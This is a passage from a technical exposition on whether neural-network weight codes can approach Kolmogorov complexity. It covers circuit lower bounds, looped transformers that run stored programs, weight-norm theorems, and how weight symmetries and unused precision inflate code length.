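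This result requires a function that is hard to approximate as well as hard to compute exactly. Pinon and colleagues show by counting that some function on n-bit inputs disagrees with every circuit whose description is shorter than 2ⁿ(1 − H(ε)) − 2 bits on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Here H(ε) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With n = 20 and ε = 0.1, the circuit's description still needs about 557,000 bits. So the converse for a fixed code fails even if we accept a network that is wrong on one input in ten.

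These functions are extremely slow to compute. For n = 20, the program above may have to decode close to 2^1,048,576 strings before it answers. Such functions are unlikely to arise in image recognition or language, and Pinon and colleagues regard this as a practical limit on the scope of their result. For functions with fast programs, the gap is much smaller.

### Why a fast program becomes a moderately sized circuit

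A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, and a finite list of rules that determines each move based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. We can record a run of t steps as a grid with one row for each step and one column for each cell of the tape.

The head can't get further than t cells from its starting point, so the grid has on the order of t² squares. Each square depends only on the same cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, and on the head's position and state if the head is at one of those three cells. A block of gates can compute each square, and the block's size depends on the machine's rules but not on t. Stacking the blocks row by row gives a circuit with on the order of t² gates that computes whatever the machine computes in t steps.

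Most of these blocks only copy a symbol that the head hasn't touched. We can avoid them by first rearranging the computation so that the head follows the same path for every input of a given length. The circuit then needs blocks only along that path. The rearrangement multiplies the number of steps by about log t, so the circuit has on the order of t log t gates. A run of 1,000 steps then needs about 10,000 blocks, compared with about a million in the simple grid.

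Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer published this construction in 1979. Pinon and colleagues use Claus-Peter Schnorr's version, which accounts for the number of rules. To convert a program of p bits, they build its text into the machine's rules, which makes the number of rules proportional to p. The circuit then has at most a constant times p · t log t gates, where t is about n^c. Each gate takes a number of bits proportional to log n to list, so the circuit's length is at most of order p · n^c log² n bits, and its ratio to the program's length is at most of order n^c log² n. Pinon and colleagues note that a different design of the time-limited machine would remove one of the two logarithmic factors.

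Ignoring constant factors, n^c log² n is about 441,000 for n = 100 and c = 2, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A weaker version of the converse therefore holds for functions with fast programs, in which some weight code is longer than the program by at most a polynomial factor. The factor arises because a program can repeat a few instructions a million times just by including the number one million, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each pass.

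### Parity needs weights for every input

The Python program `lambda x:sum(x)%2` computes parity, whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, for inputs of every length. It is only 17 characters, or 136 bits, long. It also runs quickly, because it needs only one pass over the input.

To compute the parity of n bits, a network without weight sharing needs at least one non-zero weight for each input. Flipping any bit changes the parity, and an input with no non-zero weight can't affect the output. The number of non-zero weights therefore grows with n, and so does the length of any code that uses at least a fixed number of bits for each one.

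We can compute the parity of n bits with a chain of n − 1 copies of the XOR network. The first copy combines the first two inputs, and each later copy combines the result so far with the next input. Each copy has nine parameters, which take 15 bits with the Huffman code from the last section. The wiring follows one rule for the whole chain, so it adds only a few bits to the description of the architecture.

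The circuit format of Pinon and colleagues gives a longer code because it lists every connection. An XOR takes four gates: the OR of the two bits, their AND, a NOT, and a final AND. For 20 inputs, the circuit has 20 input nodes and 76 gates. The format uses 17 bits for each of these 96 nodes and 12 for the header, or 1,644 bits in total.

| Input bits | Python program | Weights of the XOR chain | Circuit as a list of gates |
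|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 136 bits | 285 bits | 1,644 bits |
| 1,000 | 136 bits | 14,985 bits | 144,906 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 136 bits | 14,999,985 bits | 244,999,846 bits |

The table leaves out the Python interpreter, the network interpreter and the Huffman table, which add the same amounts at every input length. A cleverer circuit would help only a little, because Schnorr proved in 1974 that parity needs at least 3(n − 1) gates even if NOT gates are free, and the chain of XORs already achieves this minimum.

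Pinon and colleagues use parity to show that the gap for fast programs grows with n. Any circuit for parity has at least n nodes, and listing them takes on the order of n log n bits, while the program has constant length. The ratio of circuit length to program length is therefore at least of order n log n. The gap in the number of examples grows nearly linearly, faster than n^(1−γ) for every γ above 0. With fewer examples than that, the learner picks a circuit that ignores at least one input bit, and such a circuit gives the correct parity for exactly half of all inputs.

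The loss for parity depends on the choice of code, unlike the loss in the counting proof. A code with a repeat instruction could store the nine weights once, along with the number of copies, and a looped network achieves the same saving by reusing its weights. But this code is still fixed, so some other simple function has only long codewords in it.

### How large is the gap for fast programs?

For functions that a program can compute in n^c steps, the results above imply that the ratio of circuit length to program length grows at least like n log n and at most like n^c log² n. Pinon and colleagues show that narrowing this wide range from either end would settle major questions about computation.

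Suppose the ratio grows faster than n^(1+γ) for some γ above 0, even when we consider only programs whose length is at most a power of n. Then some problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, needs circuits with more than n^(1+τ) gates for some τ above 0. The proof uses one function that takes a program and an input and runs the program on the input for the allowed time. Fixing the program's bits turns a circuit for this function into a circuit for that program, so the circuit must be at least as large as the smallest circuits for the hard functions. The function is in P because it only runs a program under a polynomial time limit.

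Suppose instead that the ratio never grows faster than n^(1+γ), for any γ above 0 and any c. Then P is different from NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. The proof assumes that P = NP and derives a large gap. Ravi Kannan showed in 1982 that, for every k, a certain class of problems that contains NP includes one that circuits with on the order of n^k gates can't solve. If P = NP, that class equals P. Taking k = 2, the hard problem would then have a fast program of constant length, but its circuits would need more than n² gates. The implication runs only one way, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish the size of the gap.

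There is some reason to expect a large gap. Let E be the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(O(n)). If some problem in E needs circuits with 2^(ιn) gates for a constant ι above 0, then the ratio grows faster than any chosen power of n, provided that c is large enough. The construction applies the hard problem to only the first a log n bits of the input, for a large constant a. On so few bits, an exponential-time program finishes in time polynomial in n, but a circuit still needs a number of gates that grows like a high power of n. Research on whether algorithms can do without random choices relies on the same kind of assumption.

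The lower bounds proved for specific problems have been much weaker than these conjectures. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) reports that the best at the time were about 5n gates for circuits of AND, OR and NOT, and 3.1n for circuits that may use any two-input gate. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), a later preprint raised the second figure to 3.5n. Almost every function needs exponentially many gates, but proving this for any particular function is very hard. In threshold circuits, which Goldberg and colleagues describe as a discrete analogue of neural networks, each gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. As of October 2026, researchers were still trying to find an explicit function that needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits with only two layers.

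In November 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the first lower bound for general circuits that grows faster than n. The bound is for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The proof was part of a paper on matrix multiplication. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed the consequence for circuits after the paper's release.

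The paper's computer-checked proof covered a special kind of network, in which every node has three connections. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies a computer-checked translation from ordinary circuits. It turns a circuit with n inputs and s gates into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes, so a lower bound for the networks carries over to circuits, losing only a constant factor. For lists of n bits in total, a circuit for element distinctness needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, for some η above 0 that the proof doesn't specify. Comparing every pair of items takes at most 4n² gates.

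Element distinctness has a short, fast program for lists of every length, because a computer can sort the list and compare neighbouring items. It therefore raises the known gap for fast programs. In the circuit format of Pinon and colleagues, the ratio grows at least as fast as n(log n)^(1+η), compared with n log n for parity. This does not settle whether the ratio ever exceeds n^(1+γ), because n^γ eventually outgrows any power of log n, however small γ is.

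## Which networks and codes make the converse nearly true?

The converse is nearly true for networks that can act as general-purpose computers. Such a network can store the shortest program for f in some of its weights and use the others to run it. If the weight code needs about one bit for each bit of the stored program, the code length is about K(f) plus the number of bits needed to encode the other weights, which is the same for every function.

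The counting argument from the last section does not rule out a near converse for looped networks, because its search has to check what every short codeword computes, and a looped network may run forever. If the number of loops is limited, the argument applies. Any code that matches K closely on all functions must therefore include networks that run without a time limit.

### How a network runs a stored program

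Musat describes a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine, one step per pass. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a row of positions that each hold a list of numbers. In each pass, attention copies numbers between positions, and then a small layered network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) updates each position separately.

Each position plays the part of one tape cell. Its numbers record the symbol in the cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, which state the machine is in. A pass then works as follows:

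1. Attention copies the contents of the left and right neighbours into each position.
2. For each state q and symbol a, an MLP unit computes ReLU(s + v − 1). Here s is 1 if the head is at this position in state q, and v is 1 if the cell holds a. The unit outputs 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Similar units check the neighbours.
3. The active units replace the old symbol with the new one, update the state and move the head.
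4. The network adds a blank position to the end of the row, so the tape never runs out.

All the weights are −1, 0 or 1, and they depend on the machine but not on its input. If the machine is a universal Turing machine, the weights form an interpreter for programs of any length.

Software can already produce networks of this type. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes a package that takes the rules of a Turing machine and sets every weight of a network to carry them out, without training. One of its designs is a recurrent network that stores the tape in the digits of rational numbers, so it needs more digits as the tape grows. Musat's transformer uses more positions instead.

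### How small can the weights be?

Musat uses this construction to relate K(f) to the size of a network's weights. In his constant-precision looped transformers, every weight comes from a fixed, finite set of values, and the smallest non-zero value has size δ. The network can have any number of units. After each pass, its scores determine whether it outputs a symbol, which symbol it outputs, and whether it stops.

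The weight norm is the sum of |w|^p over all weights w, for a fixed p ≥ 1. For p = 2, it is the sum of squares that weight decay, a common training technique, keeps small. The non-zero weights have a smallest and a largest possible size, so the norm equals the number of non-zero weights up to a constant factor. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the norm equals that number exactly.

The theorem in the November 2026 version of the paper is that the smallest norm of any network that computes f is approximately

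δ^p · K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The proof turns networks into programs and programs into networks.

*From a network to a program.* Suppose that a network with W non-zero weights computes f. We can remove every unit that has no non-zero incoming weight, because it always holds zero. At most W units remain. We then go through them in order and record, for each non-zero incoming weight, which unit it comes from. This takes log₂ W bits per weight. The values of the weights, and the number of them at each unit, add at most a constant times W. With a fixed program that simulates the network, this gives

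K(f) ≤ W log₂ W + O(W),

where O(W) stands for a term that is at most a constant times W. A function of complexity K(f) therefore needs at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f) non-zero weights.

The November version of the paper stores a program in the positions of a network's non-zero weights. This takes fewer non-zero weights than an earlier version, which used one weight per bit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. For example, there are 41,664 ways to place three non-zero entries in an 8 by 8 matrix. This is more than 2¹⁵, so the positions of three weights can represent any string of 15 bits.

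For a program of n bits, Musat uses a b × b matrix with k non-zero entries, all equal to δ, where b is about n/(log₂ n)². There are at least (b²/k)^k such matrices, and k is just large enough to make this bound at least 2ⁿ. As n grows, the ratio of k to n/log₂ n approaches 1.

The network then has to read its own matrix. It keeps one counter for the current row and one for the current column, each made of b units of which exactly one holds a 1. Every row i also has a unit that computes

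ReLU(Wᵢⱼ + δrᵢ − δ),

where Wᵢⱼ is the row's entry in the current column j, and rᵢ is 1 for the current row and 0 for the others. In the current row, the last two terms cancel and the unit outputs Wᵢⱼ. In every other row, the sum is zero or negative, so the unit outputs 0. The counters move on by one entry per pass.

This reader adds at most 11b + 10 non-zero weights, which is negligible compared with k when n is large. The network copies the matrix's entries onto its tape one at a time. A fixed Turing machine then decodes them into a program and runs it on the input.

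### From weight norm to code length

The list of non-zero weights in the first half of the proof is itself a weight code. The smallest network for f has about K(f)/log₂ K(f) non-zero weights, and recording where each one comes from takes about log₂ K(f) bits. The code length is therefore about K(f). The ratio of the code length to K(f) tends to 1, although the difference between them can still grow without limit.

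The ratio approaches 1 slowly. For a billion-bit program, n/log₂ n is about 33 million, but Musat's formula for k gives 97 million non-zero weights in a matrix with 1.1 million columns. Naming a column takes about 20 bits, so the list is more than twice as long as the program.

### What the theorem leaves out

Musat's theorem concerns the smallest norm over all network sizes and weight settings. It implies that minimising the training loss plus λ times the norm compresses the training data almost as well as possible as the data become more complex, provided that λ grows in proportion to the logarithm of the best achievable code length and the minimisation finds the true minimum. Nobody knows that code length in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. The paper does not analyse whether training finds the true minimum.

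The theorem also requires a network that can loop for as long as the program needs. A network without loops needs a copy of the interpreter's weights for every step, and its code has to list each copy unless it can describe the repetition.

The November version of Musat's paper gives a partly negative result on whether normally distributed random weights produce a distribution over outputs similar to the universal prior. This prior, introduced by Solomonoff, is a probability distribution that favours functions with short programs, giving each function f a probability of roughly 2 to the power −K(f). Random weights might be expected to share this preference, since a short program needs few non-zero weights, and the earlier version of the paper stated that they produce a similar distribution.

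Suppose we draw all the weights independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero. If the expected number approaches a finite value μ, almost no network ever outputs anything. To produce an output, the network needs an internal number with a non-zero weight leading into it and another connecting it to the output scores. The proof bounds the probability of this by about 2μ²/d for a network with d weights. With a million weights, of which 100 are non-zero on average, the bound is about 2%.

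Neither case matches the universal prior, which gives every computable function a fixed positive probability. It remains open whether the case with ever more non-zero weights produces some other sensible distribution over programs.

### Storing the program in a prompt

Shaw and colleagues look for codes with the right property rather than for the smallest network. They start from two-part codes. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have a set of inputs and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. She first sends a network in some weight code and then sends the labels, encoded with the network's predicted probabilities. A label to which the network gives probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. The total is

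code length of the weights + sum of log₂(1/p) over the labels,

where p is the probability that the network gives to each correct label.

A two-part code is universal if, on every dataset, its shortest total code length is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. A sufficient condition is that every computable function f has a weight setting whose codeword length is at most K(f) plus a constant. This condition is the strongest form of the converse.

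A transformer with a fixed number of layers and positions can't meet this condition, since it can't compute every function. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of transformers with a growing time limit Rₜ and memory limit Rₛ. They compare each one with the shortest program that runs within the same limits. As the limits rise, that program's length falls to K(f), up to a constant.

Their construction puts Rₛ extra positions, called prompt tokens, in front of the input. Each prompt token has its own row of weights. One weight in the row stores a program bit, as 1 or −1, and the other weights are the same in every row. The layers act as the interpreter and all share one set of weights. Each layer carries out one step of a universal Turing machine, and two further layers compute the final output.

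The simplest code for these networks assigns an n-bit codeword to each weight setting that stores an n-bit program, and no codeword to any other setting. The shortest codeword for f is then exactly as long as the shortest program for f within the limits. But this code does little more than relabel programs as weight settings, and it can't describe an ordinary trained network.

A more flexible code can describe any weights. It specifies a probability distribution for each weight, and the code length depends on how far these distributions differ from a prior that many weights share. Suppose the prior puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1. Fixing a weight at either value then takes one bit. A weight beyond the end of the program can keep the prior distribution, which adds no bits, because the machine never reads that part of the program tape. The total code length is the length of the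 program plus a constant.

The number of bits needed to store a weight depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose instead that the prior is a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that we store a bit in the sign of a weight. If the weight's own distribution is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1/4, the sign is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. Storing the weight then takes 2.0 bits by Shaw and colleagues' formula, twice as many as with the two-peaked prior.

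### What each compression technique contributes

The same construction shows which standard compression techniques a weight code needs. Shaw and colleagues consider quantising the weights, choosing the number of prompt tokens to fit the program, and sharing weights between layers. They drop these techniques one by one, each time deriving an upper bound, ignoring constants, on the code length for a program of n bits.

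The last column of the table applies these bounds to a made-up case with a 10,000-bit program and limits of a million prompt tokens and a million layers. Each layer has 1,000 weights, which take 16 bits each if unquantised.

| Techniques in use | Bound on code length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, fitted prompt length, shared layers | n + log Rₛ | 10,020 bits |
| Fitted prompt length, shared layers | O(n) + log Rₛ | 160,020 bits |
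| Shared layers | O(Rₛ) | 16 million bits |
| None | O(Rₛ) + O(Rₜ) | 16 billion bits |

The term log Rₛ is the number of bits needed to state how many prompt tokens the program uses. Without quantisation, each program bit takes up a full 16-bit number. Without a fitted prompt length, the code must also describe the 990,000 prompt tokens that the program does not use. Without shared layers, the code contains a separate copy of the interpreter for every step of the computation, so its length depends on how long the program may run and hardly at all on the program itself.

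Restricting the prompt to a finite vocabulary also counts as quantisation, so Shaw and colleagues regard the first row as a fairly good result for methods that search for a better text prompt without changing the rest of the model. Their proof covers transformer encoders, which read the whole input at once, but not the decoders that most language models use to generate text token by token.

The bounds describe the best weight setting for each code. Training may miss that setting, as it did when Shaw and colleagues experimented with parity. They also stress that imitating a Turing machine makes poor use of a transformer's ability to do arithmetic in parallel.

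### Does it matter where the program is stored?

The bound can rise sharply if the program is stored in the MLP rather than in prompt tokens. In an alternative construction by Shaw and colleagues, the MLP has a separate unit for each position in the program, and the other dimension of its weight matrices also grows in proportion to the program's length n. The matrices therefore have on the order of n² entries, and the bound becomes O(n²) + log Rₛ. A 10,000-bit program would need on the order of 100 million weights.

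A common way to compress a large matrix is to replace it with the product of two thin ones. This works if the matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of a few rows. Here the rank grows in proportion to n, so the method doesn't help. Shaw and colleagues leave open whether a different construction or compression method would do better.

The reader from Musat's proof works for any square matrix whose entries are 0 or δ, so a dense matrix can store a program at one bit per entry. A program of a million bits fits into a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The reader adds at most 11,010 non-zero weights among about 11 million other entries, and listing them takes roughly 150,000 bits. The total is about 1.15 million bits plus a fixed number for the interpreter. The reader takes up a smaller share for longer programs, because its code length grows only a little faster than the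 square root of the program's length.

The saving comes from using two counters of 1,000 units each, which can select any of a million entries by row and column, whereas the construction of Shaw and colleagues uses one counter with as many values as the program has bits. In this example, the dense matrix also gives a shorter code than the sparse one, although it has more non-zero weights and therefore a larger norm. So the weight setting with the smallest norm doesn't necessarily have the shortest code.

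### Short programs as networks without loops

Networks without loops can also have short codes if the code can express repetition. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) defines a small programming language and translates its programs into ordinary layered ReLU networks. The variables are non-negative whole numbers. Programs can add, subtract, multiply by constants, compare numbers, choose between two values and run loops that count from one number to another.

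Each variable has its own unit, and each statement outside a loop becomes one or two layers. For example, the network tests whether a whole number x equals 0 by computing

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x).

For x = 0 this is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and for x = 3 it is 4 + 2 − 6 = 0.

Loops are harder, because the number of repetitions may depend on the input while the number of layers can't. Suppose no variable ever exceeds B. The network contains B + 1 identical copies of the loop's body, which is always enough. In each copy, a flag records whether the loop should still be running. If not, the network discards that copy's results and restores the old values.

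The code is a string over ten symbols, which include a repeat instruction. A program with L lines and V variables gives a network with at most 8L different layers, each with at most about 16L²V² weights of about log₂ B binary digits. Each loop needs only one repeat instruction, so the whole network has a description of at most

c · L³V² log₂ B

symbols, where c is a constant that is the same for every program.

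One of Chatterjee and Sudijono's examples is a program with 11 lines and 9 variables that decides whether a number up to N is prime. Its variables stay below N². Leaving out c, the bound for N = 10⁹ is about 6.4 million symbols, while a complete table of the answers has a billion bits. For N = 10⁶, the bound is 4.3 million symbols and the table has only a million bits, so the bound is useless at that size. They expect that a more careful analysis would reduce the powers of L and V, because most weights in each layer only copy variables from one layer to the next. But they show that some programs need a description of at least the order of L log₂ B symbols.

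A network with a short description can still be very large. The program for primes has three nested loops, and the network repeats each about N² times, so it contains about N⁶ copies of the innermost body, or about 10¹⁸ for N = 1,000. A looped network would reuse one copy and could stop as soon as it had the answer.

Every network in this code has a finite number of layers, so the counting argument still applies. The bound is consistent with that argument because the bound grows with the memory a program uses. Together, the variables hold at most about V log₂ B bits. The program for the hard function in the last section keeps a whole truth table in memory, so V or log₂ B would have to be large, and so would the bound on the description.

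Chatterjee and Sudijono use their bound to show that networks with short descriptions can predict accurately. Suppose a short program labels m random examples and, from the networks that fit them all, we choose the one with the shortest description. The probability that it mislabels a new example is at most a constant times L³V² log B / m. The learner doesn't need to know the program but must be able to find the network with the shortest description.

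### Can networks and programs always imitate each other?

The results so far need only one weight setting with a short code. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) makes two conjectures that take all weight settings into account. They compare two learners that predict labels from examples. One starts with every weight setting of a network equally likely, and the other starts with every program of a certain length equally likely. Both update these probabilities as they see data.

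Bushnaq uses real-valued weights, so he measures the complexity of a network's function by volume. He considers all weight settings whose predictions match the network's within a tolerance ε on every possible input, and calculates the fraction of weight space they fill. If the fraction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, specifying the function takes 1,000 bits. A function is therefore simpler when more of the weight space nearly reproduces it.

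The first conjecture is that the program learner predicts almost as well as the network learner, with extra error of at most the number of bits that specify the network's function, plus the length of a description of the architecture and a small term for the tolerances. This resembles the one-way bound. Bushnaq guesses that something like it is true, because a program with enough time can simulate any network to any precision.

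The second conjecture is the converse, that if a short program predicts the data well, the network learner should do almost as well, with an extra error of about the program's length plus a constant for simulating a universal machine. Bushnaq thinks this is false for architectures in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs.

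The second conjecture may hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough, but the proof was harder than he thought because a single weight setting that stores the program takes up little of the weight space. Most of the weights that the program doesn't use must be free to take any value, and it is hard to stop them from interfering with the computation.

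Shaw and colleagues avoid much of this problem by fitting the prior to the construction. Apart from the program bits, the weights in their prompt rows have fixed values that repeat from row to row. These values add nothing to the code length under the fitted prior, but each would add to it if every value were equally likely.

In all of Bushnaq's constructions, the code length of the network's weights includes the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than 1. He does not know whether a cleverer simulation would remove this factor or whether the architecture needs some further property.

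## Why do trained weights hold more bits than their function needs?

Many weight settings compute the same function, and training stops at one of them. A weight code has to record which one, although the choice makes no difference to the function.

If all the outgoing weights of a unit are zero, the unit can't affect the output, so its incoming weights can take any values. If it has 512 incoming weights in float16 and we draw each one at random from the roughly 30,700 values between −1 and 1, they contain about 7,600 random bits. Almost no such draw has a much shorter description, so the ideal code for the weights grows by about 7,600 bits while K(f) stays the same. Ten such units add about 76,000 bits, and we can add as many units as we like.

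### Counting the equivalent settings

Let N_f be the number of weight settings of an architecture A, at one precision, that compute f on a finite set of inputs. We can describe any one of them, w, by its position in the list of all N_f settings. The following program extends the search for the first matching setting:

1. Go through all weight settings of A and list those that agree with the shortest program for f on every input.
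2. Count the list, which gives N_f.
3. Read the next ⌈log₂ N_f⌉ bits as a position in the list, and print the setting at that position.

After step 2 the program knows how many bits to read, so the position needs no end marker. This gives

K(w) ≤ K(f) + K(A) + log₂ N_f + a constant.

There are few short programs, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the N_f weight settings that compute f can be printed from f and A by a program shorter than log₂ N_f − k bits. Describing w and A together also takes the bits needed to describe f, because w and A determine f. By the chain rule of algorithmic information theory, the shortest program for a pair of objects is as long, up to a constant, as the shortest program for one of them plus the shortest program that computes the other from that first program. So for nearly all of the N_f settings, K(w) is at least K(f) + log₂ N_f − K(A), minus a small number of bits.

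The slack of an ideal code on a typical w is therefore log₂ N_f, to within K(A) plus a constant. Programs have the same form of slack. Bushnaq uses the fact that appending arbitrary "garbage bits" to a short program doesn't change what it computes. If the shortest program for f has 1,000 bits, at least 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 10,000 bits compute f, and a typical one has about 9,000 bits of slack.

The XOR network has nine parameters, each equal to 0, 1, −1 or −2, which gives 262,144 settings. Of these, 20 compute XOR exactly, so N_f = 20 and log₂ N_f is 4.3 bits. Swapping the two hidden units turns each of the 20 settings into another one, so there are 10 different networks if we ignore the order of the units. One of them adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and we can replace x₁ − x₂ with x₁ − 2x₂ without changing any of the four outputs. If we add a third hidden unit with an output weight of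 0, its two incoming weights and its bias can take any of 4³ = 64 settings, and the unit can go in any of three positions. N_f is then at least 3 · 64 · 20 = 3,840, so log₂ N_f is at least 11.9 bits.

### Is a trained setting typical?

The count applies to a w drawn at random from the list, but training doesn't choose w that way. A deterministic training run is a program that prints w, so K(w) is at most the combined length of the training code, the random seed and the training data, plus a constant. The images in MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, take 376 million bits uncompressed, so this bound is too loose to be useful for a small network. But if a short program generates the data, as it does for parity or modular arithmetic, w has a short ideal code however large N_f is.

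A practical coder can't use that code, because it would have to work out the training run from the finished weights. An entropy coder treats even the pseudo-random initial weights as noise. The slack of a practical code is therefore the slack of the ideal code plus the practical code's own inefficiency, and the second part can be much larger than the first.

### How many bits do the symmetries take up?

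Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the function, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A layer of 512 different units has 512! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂ 512!, or about 3,875 bits. If the layer has 512 inputs and 16-bit weights, its weights take 4,194,304 bits, so the order accounts for less than 0.1% of them. In a layer with n units and n inputs, the order takes about log₂ n − 1.4 bits per unit and the incoming weights take 16n bits per unit, so the order's share shrinks as the layer gets wider.

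ReLU units also allow rescaling. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels this. In float16 this is exact only if c is a power of two, and the format has 30 exponents for normal numbers, so rescaling accounts for at most 5 bits per unit. If we tolerate rounding, we can set one incoming weight of each unit to 1 or −1 and save nearly all of that weight's 16 bits.

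Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only smooth transformations of the whole weight space that preserve the function of every such network (the precise condition is "quasianalytic"). They then count how many functions we need so that every function of the architecture lies within ε of one of them. With S parameters, H hidden units and G possible reorderings, the logarithm of this number is at most

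(S − H) log₂(1/ε) − log₂ G + a constant.

Rescaling removes one parameter per hidden unit, and reordering subtracts log₂ G bits once. Neither makes much difference for a large network, because H is far smaller than S.

Some architectures have a much larger symmetry. SliceGPT, a pruning method for transformers, leaves matrices between which we can insert any rotation and its inverse without changing the function. As He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) point out in *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, a rotation of vectors with D entries has D(D − 1)/2 free numbers. For the language model Llama-2-7B with a fifth of its dimensions removed, D is about 3,277, so one rotation has 5.4 million free numbers, or 86 million bits in float16. Each layer allows two such rotations. Unpruned transformers don't have this freedom, because their skip connections, which carry a layer's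 input past the layer, fix the coordinates.

In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) tested how much of this freedom an ordinary compressor can exploit, by searching for equivalent weights for SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights, that Zstandard could compress into fewer bytes. The search tried reordering, rescaling by powers of two and changing the basis inside the attention layers, and it kept only changes that left sampled outputs exactly the same. It saved 14,416 bytes out of 208.5 million, or 0.007%. The model's 30 MLP layers have 1,536 units each, and storing the order of those units takes about 52,700 bytes. A code that ignored the order would save all of those bytes, whereas the search only found an order that Zstandard could compress better.

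### Unused precision and leftover noise

Far more bits go into digits that hardly matter. Suppose we read the XOR network's output as 1 if it is above 1/2 and as 0 otherwise. The bias of its second hidden unit is −1, but any value strictly between −1.25 and −0.75 gives the same four decisions. Float16 has 767 numbers in that range, so about 9.6 of the bias's 16 bits are unnecessary. If the outputs have to be exactly 0 and 1, only −1 works.

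Koike-Akino also let the outputs change a little. The search could round off up to four low-order bits of the weights in a matrix or set small weights to zero, and it accepted a change only if the model's next-token probabilities stayed close to the original ones. A cautious version that could remove only one bit cut the compressed size of SmolLM2-135M by 6.2%, and the most probable token on held-out text stayed the same 97.3% of the time. Removing up to four bits cut the size by 20.8%, and by 23.4% for the 360-million-weight version. At nearly the same saving (20.7%), the smaller model's accuracy on several benchmarks changed by at most 0.52 percentage points, but compressing it further raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.9% on one text-completion test. These savings are thousands of times larger than those from exact symmetries, but the compressed sizes bound only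 the complexity of a nearby function, since even the cautious version changes some of the model's top predictions.

Training also leaves some weights at their random initial values. If a ReLU unit outputs 0 for every training input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero and they never move. The same happens to weights attached to an input that is always zero. In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are blank in every training image. In a first layer of 512 units, the weights from these pixels take 67 · 512 · 16 = 548,864 bits of noise, about 8.5% of the layer. Weight decay slowly removes this noise by shrinking the weights towards zero. These weights still affect the output for an image with ink in its corners, so the code can omit them only if we require agreement just on images like those in MNIST.

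The table compares the sizes for the layer with 512 inputs, 512 units and float16 weights.

| Source of freedom | Bits | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the units | 3,875 | 0.09% |
| Rescaling by powers of two | at most 2,512 | 0.06% |
| One dead unit | about 7,600 | 0.18% |
| Four unused low-order bits in every weight | 1,048,576 | 25% |
| A rotation of the 512 outputs, if the architecture allows it | 2,093,056 | 50% |

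The last row overstates the saving for a whole network, because several matrices share each rotation. For a pruned transformer with eight matrices per layer and two rotations, He and colleagues calculate a saving of about 10%.

### Getting the bits back

A code can recover the bits that it spends on an arbitrary choice by letting the choice carry other data. Suppose that we want to store the layer of 512 units followed by the rest of the network:

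1. Put the units into a standard order, for example by the size of their first weight.
2. Take 3,875 bits from the code for the rest of the network and read them as the number of a reordering.
3. Store the units in that order and delete the 3,875 bits from the file.

The decoder reads the units, sorts them into the standard order, and recovers the deleted bits from the reordering that the sort undid. The file is 3,875 bits shorter, with no information lost.

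This trick, bits-back coding, also bounds K(f). Suppose an L-bit code carries R extra bits in its free choices, so the code determines both f and those bits. If we choose the extra bits to be random relative to f, the chain rule gives K(f) + R ≤ L plus a constant for the interpreter and architecture. So K(f) is at most L − R, up to the usual small terms.

*Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces bits-back coding to a 1990 paper by Wallace. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied it to imprecise weights. In this method, training produces a bell curve Q for each weight, which is wide if the exact value hardly matters. The sender and receiver share a fixed bell curve P, the prior. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from Q and encodes that value with P, which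 takes many bits. The sender then transmits the network's errors on the training data. The receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs, run the same learning algorithm to obtain the same Q, and work out which random bits led to the chosen value.

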